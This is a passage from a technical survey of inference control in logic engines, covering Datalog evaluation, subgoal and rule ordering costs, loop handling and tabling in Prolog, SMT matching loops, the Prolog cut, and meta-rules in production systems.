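Modern Datalog engines mostly reason forward, and they use semi-naive evaluation to avoid deriving old facts again in every round. Any new fact must depend on at least one fact first derived in the previous round, so the engine only tries combinations that include one. *Distributed Datalog at Scale with Worst-Case Optimal Joins* (2026) calls this method the de facto standard, and *FlowLog* (2025) also describes it as the method of modern engines. In a small example from *Evaluation of Datalog*, an engine without it makes 35 derivations over four rounds to obtain 11 facts, while semi-naive evaluation needs little more than 11 derivations. However, semi-naive evaluation still derives facts that the question doesn't need.

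Magic sets can remove many of those, but engines don't always apply them automatically. In Soufflé, a widely used Datalog engine, the user has to switch them on, for selected relations or for the whole program. According to its documentation, the magic-set rewriting skips any relation whose rules contain negation, function-like operations or totals such as counts, and any relation that depends on such rules.

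*Adding magic to an optimising datalog compiler* (2008) notes that magic sets can also make some questions drastically slower to answer, so its compiler uses heuristics to guide the rewriting. *Rule Rewriting Revisited* (2026) notes that magic sets always add rules, which repeat part of the original rules' work. It proposes a different rewriting, static filtering, which can also simplify rules, and recommends applying it before magic sets. Tsamoura and Motik likewise combine magic sets with an analysis that deletes rules that can't contribute to the answer. Starting from the question sometimes made their system faster by orders of magnitude, but most of the improvement seems to have come from deleting rules.

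Backward engines remain competitive even at deriving everything. *Efficiency of Analysis of Transitive Relations* (Liu, Idogun and colleagues, 2025) compared Soufflé with XSB, a Prolog system with tabling, at finding every pair of points connected by a path in 12 kinds of graph. XSB was usually several times faster, except in one case that exposed a bug in it. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared the engines on narrower questions, where they expect XSB to do far better unless the forward engines use a rewriting such as magic sets.

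They also found that the wording of a rule can affect the running time much more than the choice of engine. A builder can write a rule that an ancestor's parent is an ancestor, or that an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor. Both versions give the same answers. For a single line of descent through 1,000 people, the engine has to consider about 500,000 combinations of facts with the first version and about 166 million with the second.

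## Ordering subgoals and alternative rules

An engine that reasons backward also has to decide what to try first. Most rules have several conditions, each of which becomes a subgoal, and the engine has to satisfy all of them. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, only one of them has to succeed.

### What an order of subgoals costs

Suppose a rule defines an aunt as a mother's sister, someone asks for Tillie's aunts, and the knowledge base records 10,000 pairs of a person and that person's sister. Each query to the knowledge base counts as one lookup, however many answers it returns. If the engine first looks up Tillie's mother and then that woman's sisters, it makes two lookups. If it starts with the sisters, one lookup returns all 10,000 pairs, and the engine must then use another lookup for each pair to check whether the first person is Tillie's mother, for a total of 10,001.

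Smith and Genesereth (1985), in *Ordering Conjunctive Queries*, studied how to choose such an order, and Smith revised the article as a chapter of his thesis. The cost of solving the subgoals in a given order is

c₁ + N₁c₂ + N₂c₃ + …

For example, c₂ is the average work needed to solve the second subgoal once, and N₂ is the number of ways to satisfy the first two subgoals together. The engine solves the first subgoal once, the second subgoal once for each answer to the first, and so on. For Tillie's aunts, the formula gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for the better order and 1 + 10,000 × 1 = 10,001 for the other.

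Ledeniov and Markovitch (1998) point out in *The Divide-and-Conquer Subgoal-Ordering Algorithm for Speeding up Logic Inference* that if the engine looks for every answer, the order of the subgoals changes the amount of work but not the answers. But this assumes that the engine can list all the answers to whichever subgoal it takes first. It can't list every number above 100, for example, and it may be able to look up the group that a directory belongs to without being able to list all the directories in a group. Smith warns that an engine which treats an incomplete list as complete may report that no files match a request, which could be disastrous if somebody then deletes files because of that report. He treats such a subgoal as requiring infinite work until the engine knows the values the subgoal needs.

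The engine must estimate the numbers in the formula, since counting the answers would require solving the problem first. Stabler and Elcock use a formula from Chat-80, an earlier Prolog program that answered questions in ordinary language, in *Knowledge Representation in an Efficient Deductive Inference System*. It divides the number of facts in a relation by the number of different values that can fill each place whose value is already known. If the 10,000 sister facts concern 5,000 people, the estimate is two sisters per person. Smith notes that general knowledge can give a better estimate. For example, everybody has two natural parents, however many parent facts the knowledge base holds.

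### A file search with eight conditions

One of Smith's examples comes from a Stanford project on programs that carry out users' requests to an operating system. A user wants all files in the Scribe document format that are longer than 100 pages and belong to a member of the user's directory group. Written out, this request has eight conditions. The machine holds about 10,000 files in about 100 directories, with about 50 files in a directory and 10 directories in a group.

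Smith assumes that the work of solving a subgoal is proportional to the number of answers it returns. The work for an order is then measured by adding up the number of partial answers after each step. In the table, f is a file, s its size, d its directory, g a group and u the user's current directory.

| Order as written | Partial answers | Better order | Partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is a file | 10,000 | u is the current directory | 1 |
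| f is in Scribe format | 10,000 | u belongs to group g | 1 |
| f has size s | 10,000 | d belongs to group g | 10 |
| s is over 100 | 10,000 | f is in directory d | 500 |
| f is in directory d | 10,000 | f has size s | 500 |
| d belongs to group g | 10,000 | s is over 100 | 500 |
| u belongs to group g | 100,000 | f is in Scribe format | 500 |
| u is the current directory | 1,000 | f is a file | 500 |
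| **Total** | **161,000** | **Total** | **2,512** |

The better order takes about a sixty-fourth as much work. The figures are rough because Smith knows several of the quantities only to within a factor of ten and counts the tests for size and format as if every file passed them. But the engine clearly does better starting from the one known directory than from all the files on the machine.

Trying every order at the same time is no alternative, because eight conditions have 40,320 possible orders and each would need its own processor.

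### Where simple ordering heuristics go wrong

The cheapest-first heuristic produces the better order in the table. At each step, the engine picks the subgoal with the fewest expected answers, given the values that will be available by then.

The same heuristic does badly on a request for the files in one particular directory that are shorter than ten pages. There are only nine possible sizes and about 50 files in the directory, so the engine starts by listing the sizes, which does nothing to narrow down the files. It then pairs each size with each file and has about 450 combinations to check. If it had started with the files, it could have looked up the size of each one and compared it with ten. Smith estimates the work at about 1,000 for the cheapest-first order and about 100 for the better one.

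Cheapest-first can also choose a worse order when it ranks subgoals by the work needed to solve them rather than by their number of answers. In an example from Ledeniov and Markovitch, one subgoal takes 10 units of work to solve and another takes 2, and each has two answers. Starting with the easier subgoal takes 2 + 2 × 10 = 22 units, because the engine has to solve the harder one once for each answer to the easier one. The reverse order takes 10 + 2 × 2 = 14.

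Another heuristic, choosing a next subgoal that shares an unknown value with the last one, can enlarge the search. Smith tests it on a search for a printer in a certain building that can print a bow-tie symbol. The building has three printers with at least 50 fonts each, and only four fonts contain the symbol. Under this heuristic, the program goes from the printers to their fonts and then to the symbol, which produces more than 150 partial answers. Finding the three printers, then the four fonts that contain the symbol, and then checking which printer has which font produces at most 3 + 12 + 12 = 27, although the first two subgoals share no unknown value.

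Even the best order leaves some wasted work. Suppose somebody asks for a president who has both a brother and a sister living in Massachusetts, and the engine finds a president with a suitable brother but no sister. A simple engine goes back and tries his other brothers, which can't help, while an engine with selective backtracking goes straight to the next president. But Smith finds that selective backtracking saves almost no work in the file search.

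### Searching for the best order

Finding the best order for subgoals is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time for every set. However, the engine can often find the best order without trying them all.

Smith's method starts with an empty order of subgoals. It repeatedly takes the partial order that requires the least work so far and extends it by one subgoal, creating a new order for each subgoal that remains. Adding a subgoal never reduces the work, so once the order requiring the least work is complete, no other order can require less.

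Smith also proves that many orders can't be the best under his cost measure. If the later of two neighbouring subgoals would have fewer answers in the earlier one's place, swapping them lowers the cost without changing anything before or after them. Ruling out orders that such a swap would improve leaves at most 1,385 of the 40,320 orders of eight subgoals. In the file search, the method examines only 18 orders, because most of the conditions can't come first.

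A much faster method works if the subgoals share no unknown values, which is often the case once a question has filled in some of a rule's variables. In the rule for fathers, for example, if the question already names the father, checking that he is male doesn't affect the search for his children.

Suppose two such subgoals have costs c₁ and c₂ and give n₁ and n₂ answers on average. Solving the first and then the second costs c₁ + n₁c₂, and the opposite order costs c₂ + n₂c₁. Later subgoals run n₁n₂ times either way. Rearranging the two sums shows that subgoal 1 should come first if

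(n₁ − 1)/c₁ < (n₂ − 1)/c₂.

The engine can therefore calculate (n − 1)/c for every subgoal and sort them from lowest to highest. Ledeniov and Markovitch give an example with three subgoals:

| Subgoal | Cost | Average number of answers | (n − 1)/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| r | 5 | 0.1 | −0.18 |

Sorting gives the order r, p, q, which takes 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 units of work. The worst order, q, p, r, takes 95. Subgoal r goes first because it usually has no answer, and when it has none, the engine can skip the other two.

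If subgoals share unknown values, solving one changes how many answers to expect from another, so sorting alone may not find the best order. Ledeniov and Markovitch's method divides the subgoals into groups that share unknown values. Within each group, it tries putting each subgoal first. Solving that subgoal fixes some of the values, which may split the rest into smaller groups. The method orders those the same way, then merges the results. It always finds the best order if the estimates are right. Its running time can grow as fast as the number of possible orders, but is usually polynomial because most rules have few shared unknowns.

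### Choosing which rule to try first

If any of several rules can answer a question and one answer is enough, the engine should consider how likely each rule is to succeed as well as what it costs. Suppose rule A costs 10 to try and succeeds with probability 0.5, while rule B costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.2. The engine tries the second rule only if the first one fails, so the average costs are:

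- A first: 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11
- B first: 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10

B should go first, although it is less likely to succeed. The engine has a 0.6 probability of finding an answer with either order.

In general, trying A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, and trying B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if

p_A/c_A > p_B/c_B.

The engine should therefore start with the rule that has the highest probability of success per unit of work. Here B's ratio is 0.2/2 = 0.1 and A's is 0.5/10 = 0.05, so B goes first. With more than two rules, swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks this order reduces the average work, so the engine can sort all the rules by this ratio. This order is closely related to the one for independent subgoals. On average, the engine continues n times after a subgoal with n answers and 1 − p times after a rule with success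 probability p. Replacing n with 1 − p turns the subgoal ratio (n − 1)/c into −p/c.

Many rules only lead to further subgoals, so their success depends on what the engine does next. Replacing "find Rob's sibling" with "find another child of Rob's parent" doesn't produce an answer by itself. Smith therefore groups a step with the best steps that can follow it and calculates a ratio for the whole group. He applies this to the five facts and a few of the rules in the family knowledge base. He counts an inference step as 1 unit of work and a lookup as 0.1, and the goal is to find one sibling of any of the five people.

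| Where the engine looks | Probability of success | Average cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded brother | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Another child of the father | 0.3 | 3.19 | 0.094 |
| Another child of the mother | 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.068 |

The engine should look for a recorded brother first, then go through the father, then through the mother. Trying the mother takes little effort because the engine has already applied the shared-parent rule by then. On average, this order takes about 4.5 units of effort and finds a sibling half the time. Even this small example has 880,308,000 possible sequences of steps, but Smith's method builds the best one from the last steps backward without comparing them all. Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane had proved a similar result in 1975. Smith's version also allows for steps that may turn out to be impossible, and he presents it as a conjecture because he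 had not checked every detail of the proof.

Smith's probabilities are also estimates. He calculates a 0.3 probability of having a sibling through the father, but the true figure is 0.6, because three of the five people (Rob, Pat and Larry) have one. His calculation assumes that the father facts are spread at random, but Bill is the father in all three. Treitel and Genesereth's estimates for rule directions are wrong in the same way when the data is uneven.

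### When alternatives affect each other

The ratio also assumes that trying one rule doesn't change how much work another takes or its chance of success. This assumption fails when rules are redundant. Suppose B takes 3 units of work instead of 2, and A can answer every question that B can. B's ratio is still higher than A's, but trying B first takes 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 units on average. Since B always fails when A does, the engine can drop B and use only A, which takes 10.

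Storing answers causes a different problem, because it can change which rule should go first. Suppose B takes 5 units of work, 4 of them on a subgoal that A also has to solve. Without stored answers, trying A first takes 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 units on average, and trying B first takes 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. If the engine keeps the answer to the shared subgoal, whichever rule runs second takes 4 units less. Trying A first then takes 10.5 units on average, and trying B first takes 9.8. Smith could not extend his method to cover this, but he notes that storing answers only reduces the work for a given order, so the order his method finds may be good enough.

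The number of answers the user wants also affects how the rules should be ordered. If the user wants every answer, the engine must try all the rules, and Ledeniov and Markovitch point out that the order of the rules then makes no difference to the total time. If the user wants exactly two, there may be no single best order. Smith imagines a fast rule that may give one answer, a slower rule that always gives one, and a very slow rule that always gives at least two. The engine should try the fast rule first. If it succeeds, the slower rule can supply the other answer. If it fails, the engine will need the very slow rule anyway and should go straight to it.

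Some builders use a simpler policy of putting facts before rules. Stabler and Elcock's program does this whenever someone adds to the knowledge base, because answers from facts usually take less computation to find. In Prolog, this order can also keep a recursive rule from leading the engine down an infinite branch before it reaches the fact it needs.

### Choosing the order early or late

A builder can fix the order when writing a rule, have the program choose it each time it uses the rule to answer a question, or let the program change it during the search. These options range from what Smith calls compile-time control to run-time control.

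Ledeniov and Markovitch give an example in which the best order of subgoals depends on the question. Their rule says that X is Y's uncle if X is the brother of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. To find Ishmael's nephews and nieces, the engine should look for his siblings first and then for their children, which takes 10 steps. If it starts with parents and children, it goes through every such pair in the knowledge base, which takes 4,006 steps when there are 1,000 pairs. But if the question asks for Jacob's uncles, starting with his parents is better. No single order suits both questions, but a builder can store a separate order for each combination of known and unknown values.

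When a question arrives, the program knows which values the question supplies and what the knowledge base currently contains, but it still has to use averages for values it will find during the search. In the file search, it expects 50 files in a directory, but some directories hold only a few and others hold hundreds. Choosing the order again after every answer would account for this variation, but it would also repeat the ordering work throughout the search, so Smith suggests reordering only if the actual number of answers is far from the estimate. He also recommends storing orders for common questions and choosing the order at run time for the rest.

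Experiments that Ledeniov and Markovitch published in 1998 show that ordering subgoals can take more time than it saves. They generated 100 artificial Prolog programs and ordered each rule's subgoals whenever the engine used the rule, using estimates of the work each subgoal would take, learned from earlier questions. Compared with random ordering, their method cut inference time by a factor of about 25 and total time, including the ordering, by a factor of about 10. A method similar to Smith and Genesereth's found orders that were just as good, but finding them took about 180 times as long as the inference itself, so its total time was nearly six times that of random ordering.

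A random order is easy to beat, so Ledeniov and Markovitch also tested seven existing programs whose subgoals people had already ordered. Their method made a program about a computer network 5.6 times faster and a program about moral reasoning 4.2 times faster. A planning program gained only 5 per cent. A program that reverses lists became about 15 per cent slower, because its programmer had already chosen the best order and the engine spent time confirming it.

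These timings come from a 1990s Prolog interpreter, so they don't show how much a current engine would gain. Sharma and colleagues were still looking for better ways to order Cyc's subgoals in 2016. Ledeniov and Markovitch proposed running their method at compile time for languages that declare in advance which values each rule will receive. The method would run once for each permitted combination of values, leaving no ordering to do at run time.

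## Stopping loops and runaway inference

Backward reasoning can go on forever even if the engine takes its subgoals in a good order. Smith, who studied this problem with Michael Genesereth and Matthew Ginsberg, distinguishes two forms. In repeating inference, the engine keeps returning to the same subgoal. In divergent inference, it keeps producing new subgoals.

Smith's example of repetition comes from a program that reasons about electrical circuits. One of its rules is that if x connects to y and y connects to z, then x connects to z. Suppose a user asks for everything A connects to. To use the rule backward, the engine must first find something A connects to, which is the original question again. It can then apply the rule to that subgoal, and so on until it runs out of memory.

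His example of divergence is the rule that a number is an integer if the number one below it is an integer. To determine whether 2.5 is an integer, the engine checks 1.5, then 0.5, then −0.5, and so on. A check for repeated subgoals finds nothing, because every subgoal is new.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

A breadth-first engine tries all short chains of inference before longer ones, so an infinite chain can't keep it from finding an answer elsewhere. But if there is an infinite chain, the search still never ends when the user wants every answer or when no answer exists.

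Forward reasoning with the circuit rule does end, for the same reason that it ends in Datalog, but the engine derives every connection in the circuit to answer a question about one point. With some other rules, forward reasoning never ends. For example, given the rule that each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, the engine keeps computing Fibonacci numbers forever.

Prolog programmers usually rewrite the rules to avoid loops. They might store only immediate connections as facts, and add a rule that x connects to z if x connects immediately to some y that connects to z. This works well for finding what A connects to, but badly for finding what connects to D, because the engine starts by listing every immediate connection in the circuit. Smith adds that such rewriting is fragile, since the loop comes back if A connects immediately to B and somebody enters the fact that B connects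 immediately to A.

### When the engine can drop a repeated subgoal

If one answer is enough, the engine can drop any subgoal that repeats a question higher up in the same chain, or that is a special case of one. If a proof contains such repeats, the steps below the deepest one contain no further repeats and already answer the question higher up. The engine can use those steps directly, which gives a shorter proof. A yes-or-no question needs only one answer, so the engine can always drop its repeats.

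This reasoning applies to each subgoal separately. A user may want just one power supply that A connects to, but the engine may have to check several of A's connections to find it. Because the engine may need more than one answer to the subgoal about connections, it can't simply drop repeats of that subgoal.

MYCIN was stricter and never used the same rule twice in one chain. Shapiro and McKay, in *Inference with Recursive Rules* (1980), cite it as incomplete for this reason. With the usual two rules for ancestors, such a ban would let an engine find parents and grandparents but no great-grandparents. Smith explains that the ban did no harm in MYCIN because its rules had no unknown values left to fill in once the program knew which case it was reasoning about. Using a rule again could therefore only lead back to the same subgoal.

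MYCIN also had rules whose conditions mention their own conclusion, such as "if there is already some evidence for this infection, and the patient has this symptom, then there is more evidence for the infection". Taken literally, such a rule lets the program keep raising its confidence because of a single symptom. MYCIN therefore tried all the other rules for the same conclusion first, then applied each self-referencing rule once. Smith regards the condition about existing evidence as control information, since it specifies when the rule is worth trying.

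Dropping a subgoal can cause errors later if the engine stores its results. In another of Smith's examples, the knowledge base lists Stacey and Brooks as Martha's sons and Jan as her daughter, and a user asks for Martha's sons. The engine finds both, then uses the rule that a son is a male child and looks for Martha's children. It finds Jan through the rule that daughters are children. The rule that sons are children would require it to look for Martha's sons again, which is the original question, so it drops that subgoal. The user still gets the right answer, but if the engine stores the number of children it found, it records that Martha has one child instead of three.

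### When the engine has to suspend it

Dropping repeated subgoals loses answers if the user wants them all. Suppose the circuit's facts are that A connects to B, B to C, and C to D. The engine can look up B, but it needs the rule to find C and D, and the rule begins with the repeated subgoal. If the engine drops that subgoal, it returns only B.

Smith's method suspends the repeated subgoal instead. The engine tries every other way to answer the original question and stores the answers it finds. It then uses them as answers to the suspended subgoal, which may produce further answers to the original question. It uses those the same way, and stops when no new answers appear.

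Stopping at that point is safe because the repeated subgoal is a copy of the original question, so searching it in full would repeat the same steps with the same facts. If one more level of repetition gives no new answers, the level below it has nothing new to work with, and Smith proves by induction that no deeper level can help. When the user wants every answer, leaving out the deeper levels can only reduce the search. But a user who wants only a few answers can sometimes get them faster by repeating the rule once more than by following a long chain of other rules.

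An engine can stop sooner if it has information about how many answers exist. Smith describes an income tax program from the 1980s that needed nearly fifteen minutes and hundreds of subgoals to find one person's siblings, even though it dropped circular subgoals. Adding the number of parents a person has, and the fact that nobody has more than one mother or father, cut both the time and the number of subgoals to about a third.

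The suspension method is older than Smith's proof. He credits it to Fischer Black in 1968 and notes that McKay and Shapiro rediscovered it. McKay and Shapiro had designed their system to avoid solving the same subgoal twice. Each process working on a subgoal stored the answers it had sent to other processes and never sent the same answer twice. A recursive rule linked the processes in a ring, and the program stopped once no new answers were circulating, so it needed no extra mechanism for recursion.

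In *Using Active Connection Graphs for Reasoning with Recursive Rules*, McKay and Shapiro (1981) compare this with the language MicroPLANNER, which had a command for checking whether the engine had already entered a rule with the same values. The programmer had to add that command by hand, and could easily miss a loop made of several harmless-looking definitions, such as "a limb is a leg or an arm" and "a leg is a limb". Their own system also reuses work on subgoals that are similar but not identical. If it is already answering a more general subgoal, it keeps only the answers that fit the narrower one.

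### Tabling

Logic programmers now call this technique tabling. In SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of Prolog, programmers switch tabling on for the relations that need it. According to the SWI-Prolog manual, the engine then stores the answers to each tabled subgoal and suspends a subgoal that calls a copy of itself.

Suppose there are links from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Two rules define what a point can reach:

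```
reach(x, y) ← link(x, y)
reach(x, y) ← link(x, z), reach(z, y)
```

Suppose A links to B, B links to C, and C links back to A, and we ask Prolog what A can reach. Ordinary Prolog searches depth-first, following one chain as far as it goes before trying another. It finds B through the direct link, then searches from B and finds C, then searches from C and finds A. It then searches from A again and repeats the cycle, printing B, C, A, B, C, A without end.

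With tabling, the engine creates one table for each of three subgoals: what A can reach, what B can reach, and what C can reach. When the third subgoal leads back to the first, the engine suspends it there and uses the answers in A's table. One possible order of events is:

| Step | A's table | B's table | C's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine follows the direct links | B | C | A |
| C's suspended search uses A's stored answer | B | C | A, B |
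| C's answers go into B's table | B | C, A, B | A, B |
| B's answers go into A's table | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B |
| C's search resumes with A's new answers | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B, C |

C's last new answer is already in B's table, so nothing changes and the engine stops, having found that A can reach B, C and itself. Treating C's table as complete after the second step, when the table still lacks C, would be the same mistake as recording one child for Martha.

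A SWI-Prolog notebook applies tabling to a railway network, with rules that make connections run both ways and chain together. Either rule alone is enough to send Prolog into an infinite loop, and tabling prevents this without the programmer having to add loop checks. In the forum post *Tabling doesn't work in 8.4.0?*, a beginner runs the same rules and hits the one-gigabyte limit on stack memory. The posted program is missing the `:-` that would make its first line an instruction to switch tabling on.

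The manual names two drawbacks. The tables take up memory, and the engine doesn't automatically update them when the facts change. In the example, the engine stores nine answers to return three. If somebody then deletes the link from C to A, the old table still lists A among the points that A can reach.

Tabling doesn't stop divergent inference either. If the engine tables the integer rule, it creates one table for 2.5, another for 1.5, another for 0.5, and so on.

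### Proving that a divergent search is hopeless

To cut off a divergent search without losing answers, the engine needs a proof that the remaining subgoals can't succeed. Suppose the smallest integer in the knowledge base is 2. The subgoals after 2.5 keep getting smaller, so once they fall below 2, no stored fact can match them. Smith turns this into a general theorem. The engine has to find a property, such as "below 2", that meets three conditions:

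- No stored fact matches a subgoal with this property.
- If a subgoal has the property, so does every subgoal that the looping rules produce from it.
- No other rule can answer a subgoal with the property.

The engine can then drop any subgoal in the loop that has the property. Checking a proposed property is often easy, but finding one can be very hard. Smith suggests trying numerical limits first, such as the length of a list or a person's date of birth.

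A limit on nesting can stop runaway inference from rules like "a person is Jewish if the person's mother is Jewish". An engine that tries to prove Job is Jewish without looking up who his mother is will generate subgoals about his mother, his mother's mother, and so on. If the most deeply nested fact in the knowledge base is about Job's mother's mother, and no rule can reduce the nesting, the engine can drop every more deeply nested subgoal.

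One extra rule can invalidate this kind of argument. Suppose a number is also an integer if the number two above it is an integer. Then 1.5 leads to 3.5, so being below 2 no longer guarantees failure. Smith's solution works because the order of steps doesn't matter. Going down one and up two reaches the same number as going up two and down one. From 2.5, the engine can therefore ignore the step down and go up to 4.5. If the largest stored integer is 3, the same argument lets it ignore further steps up, so it goes down to 3.5 and then to 2.5. The search ends there because it has returned to the original question. If one of the steps had an irrational length, such as √2, the engine would never return exactly to 2.5, and these arguments would not end the search.

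### Triggers and matching loops

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are provers that combine logic with built-in methods for arithmetic and other theories. Program verifiers use them to check that software meets its specification. An SMT solver's core works on statements about particular things, so to use a general statement, the solver instantiates it by replacing its variables with particular terms. A trigger is a pattern attached to a general statement, and the solver makes an instance whenever a term in the problem matches the pattern.

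The statement "for all x, f(x) < f(g(x))" with the trigger f(x) can keep a solver adding facts forever. If f(a) appears in the problem, it matches the trigger, so the solver adds f(a) < f(g(a)). This contains the new term f(g(a)), which also matches, so the solver adds f(g(a)) < f(g(g(a))), and so on. This is a matching loop, a form of divergent inference because each step produces a new term.

The term f(a) doesn't match the trigger f(g(x)). If f(g(a)) appears in the problem, the solver adds f(a) < f(g(a)), which contains no new term that matches the trigger. This trigger prevents the loop, but the solver may miss an instance it needs.

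For example, suppose the problem also says that no value of f is greater than f(a), which contradicts the first statement. With the trigger f(x), which can loop forever, the solver adds f(a) < f(g(a)), then applies the new statement to f(g(a)) and finds the contradiction after two instances. With the safe trigger f(g(x)), it never creates f(g(a)), so it never finds the contradiction.

Lynch and Miner's *Complete Trigger Selection in Satisfiability Modulo First-Order Theories* (2023) identifies conditions under which using triggers doesn't make a solver miss proofs. A theorem prover first applies resolution to the general statements, working only on selected parts of each clause, until no new clauses follow. If the solver then uses those same parts as triggers, it is complete. With a suitable ordering and a stricter selection, it also always halts. However, the resolution stage may never finish,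 and the result covers only solvers whose sole extra component is instantiation, which excludes arithmetic.

Solvers can also rely less on triggers. *Finding Conflicting Instances* (2014) proposed looking first for instances that directly contradict the solver's current assumptions. In *Extending SMT Solving with Non-Ground Clause Learning* (2026), Briefs and Weidenbach write that instantiation is still the main way SMT solvers handle general statements. They propose a method that learns new general statements from contradictions between instances, but their proof that it terminates holds only under certain restrictions.

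### How a runaway shows in a log

Becker, Müller and Summers, in *The Axiom Profiler* (2019), present a tool that finds matching loops in the logs of the SMT solver Z3. Their small example is about an array in memory. One general statement is that the location after slot i is slot i + 1, and any mention of a slot triggers it. Each instance therefore mentions another slot, which triggers the next instance. Z3 made about 5,000 instances of the example's general statements before it stopped and returned "unknown", and it stopped only because Becker and colleagues had limited the depth to 100.

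A count shows which statements the solver used most, but a high count doesn't prove a loop. The tool therefore draws a graph of which instance led to which. In a matching loop, the graph contains a long chain in which the same statements repeat in the same order. Each round starts from a term that the previous round produced, and the term grows each time, for example from i + 1 to i + 2.

In the array example, a stricter trigger reduced the number of instances to about 1,400. Most of these came from a statement whose trigger matched pairs of slots, so their number grew with the square of the number of slots. Letting Z3 rewrite that statement reduced the count to 152, but the log still contained a second loop, in which two statements triggered each other through an equation.

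Becker and colleagues also ran the tool on 34,159 files from the test suites of five program verifiers. It flagged 51 files in which a sequence repeated at least ten times. They checked these by hand and found 28 matching loops that were new to the verifiers' developers. Some of the other flagged files had long chains for a legitimate reason, such as applying one statement to each successive version of a program's memory. Experts evidently miss loops even in polished test files. One reason is that a solver may find its contradiction before the loop slows it down, but a small change to the problem can then make the solver much slower.

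### Depth limits, and why no test catches everything

A depth limit stops both repeating and divergent inference, because the engine abandons any chain that exceeds a fixed length. The limit can also cut off correct answers. Smith gives a rule that derives each answer from the previous one, so the second answer needs one use of the rule, the third needs two, and so on. If the limit allows ten uses, the engine returns only the first eleven answers, even if there are more.

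A limit on depth can still allow too much work, because the number of chains can grow exponentially with their length. A builder may also want to limit the number of subgoals or answers. For tabling, SWI-Prolog has such limits, called tripwires, and runs a special procedure when a program exceeds one.

Smith suggests that when a chain gets unusually long, the engine should check whether it keeps using the same rule. This takes more work because the engine has to count the uses within each chain separately. If the count is high, the engine can try to prove that the search is hopeless. That proof may take a lot of computation, but any finite amount is worthwhile if the alternative is an infinite loop.

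The engine can also check for possible endless loops when someone enters a rule. Smith looks for rules that form a ring, in which each rule's conclusion matches a condition of the next and the same values can satisfy all the matches. For example, "P(x) implies Q(x)" and "Q(B) implies P(A)" seem to form a ring, but x would have to be both A and B. Smith conjectures that, with finitely many facts, only a true ring can produce an infinite chain. A ring does not always make the engine run forever, because the engine may get all its answers before it enters the loop, or a condition may fail and end the chain.

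Turing's result about halting programs means that no test can determine in every case whether a search will end, because rules can imitate any computer program, with one subgoal for each state the program passes through. Any test that always returns an answer must therefore miss some runaway searches or stop some that would have ended on their own. If the imitated program returns to an earlier state, a subgoal repeats and the engine can detect the loop. But a program can also run forever without repeating a state, for instance by counting upward.

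## Writing control knowledge as explicit rules

Builders often know things about the search that the rules leave out. They may know that a rule rarely succeeds, that one answer is enough, or that a slow test should wait until faster ones have failed. The engine can use this knowledge only if the program contains it in some form. The builder can order the rules to reflect it, add control commands to them, give each rule a priority, or write separate rules about when to use the others.

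### Rule order and the cut

Prolog tries rules in the order they appear in the program, and the conditions of each rule from left to right. Programmers control the search by arranging both, but the program doesn't record why they chose a particular order. Someone who later inserts a rule in the wrong place can undo the arrangement without noticing.

Prolog also has a command called the cut, written `!`. When the engine reaches a cut, it commits to the choices it has made since it started on the current subgoal. It won't look for other answers to the conditions before the cut or try any other rule for that subgoal.

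Suppose a library charges children nothing and everybody else 5 pounds a year:

```
fee(x, 0) ← child(x), !
fee(x, 5)
```

If Pat is a child and somebody asks what Pat pays, the engine finds the answer 0, and the cut stops it from trying the next rule. But if somebody asks whether Pat pays 5, the rule for children doesn't match, because it has a 0 where the question has a 5. The engine never reaches the cut, so it tries the next rule and answers yes.

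The mistake is possible because the rule `fee(x, 5)` is false as it stands. It gives the right fee only if the engine has already ruled out children. If the programmer adds the condition that x is not a child, the engine answers both questions correctly, and the cut only saves it from trying a rule that would fail. Prolog programmers call a cut that only saves work "green" and one that changes the answers "red".

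Georgeff (1979), in *A Framework for Control in Production Systems*, distinguishes control that only makes a program faster from control that determines what the solutions are. Without the first kind, the program would still find the same solutions, given enough time. Georgeff complains that Prolog and similar systems use the same mechanisms for both, which makes it hard to predict what a program will do or to check its solutions.

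### Conflict resolution

The problem is more serious in production systems, whose rules pair a condition with an action. The conditions test a collection of current facts, called the working memory, and the actions change it. At each step, the conditions of several rules may hold. These rules form the conflict set, and conflict resolution is the method for choosing which of them to run.

Suppose an online shop has one rule that charges postage on every order and another that waives postage for regular customers. Both match an order from a regular customer. A specificity strategy selects the rule with the narrower condition, so the engine waives the charge. If the engine runs the general rule first, it may charge the customer before it reaches the exception.

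Another common strategy is recency, which prefers rules that match the newest facts in working memory. This tends to keep the engine on one line of reasoning, because each step produces the facts that the next one uses. According to van Harmelen's doctoral thesis, *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (1989), the production-system language OPS5 let builders choose between recency and specificity, while many other systems had a single fixed strategy.

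Builders can also give each rule a numerical priority. Davis (1980) describes in *Meta-Rules* how this goes wrong. Suppose a builder wants every process in group A to run before every process in group B. The system can't express this directly, so the builder gives group A priority 6 and group B priority 5. Later, for an unrelated reason, the program lowers group A to 4. Group B now runs first, and nothing in the program shows that the two numbers were connected. The original programmer can make the same mistake after forgetting why they chose the numbers.

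### How Davis's meta-rules work

Davis proposed writing such advice as meta-rules, whose conclusions are about the use of other rules. Those other rules are at the object level, where the program reasons about its subject matter, while meta-rules are at the meta level, where it reasons about how to do that reasoning.

He developed them in TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people build expert systems such as MYCIN. His published examples are rules for recommending investments, made by replacing a few words in MYCIN's medical rules so that infections become investments.

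Davis was concerned about knowledge bases in which a hundred rules might bear on the same question. He preferred to let many rules apply and give the program advice about choosing among them. A builder could instead give each rule narrower conditions so that fewer apply at once, but would then have to compare every new rule with all the existing ones, and might have to revise their conditions again after any change to the knowledge base.

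One of his object-level rules, Rule 27, recommends the company Pacific Gas and Electric for a long-term, low-risk investment if the economy is headed for a recession. The recommendation has a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two meta-rules can affect when the program uses this rule:

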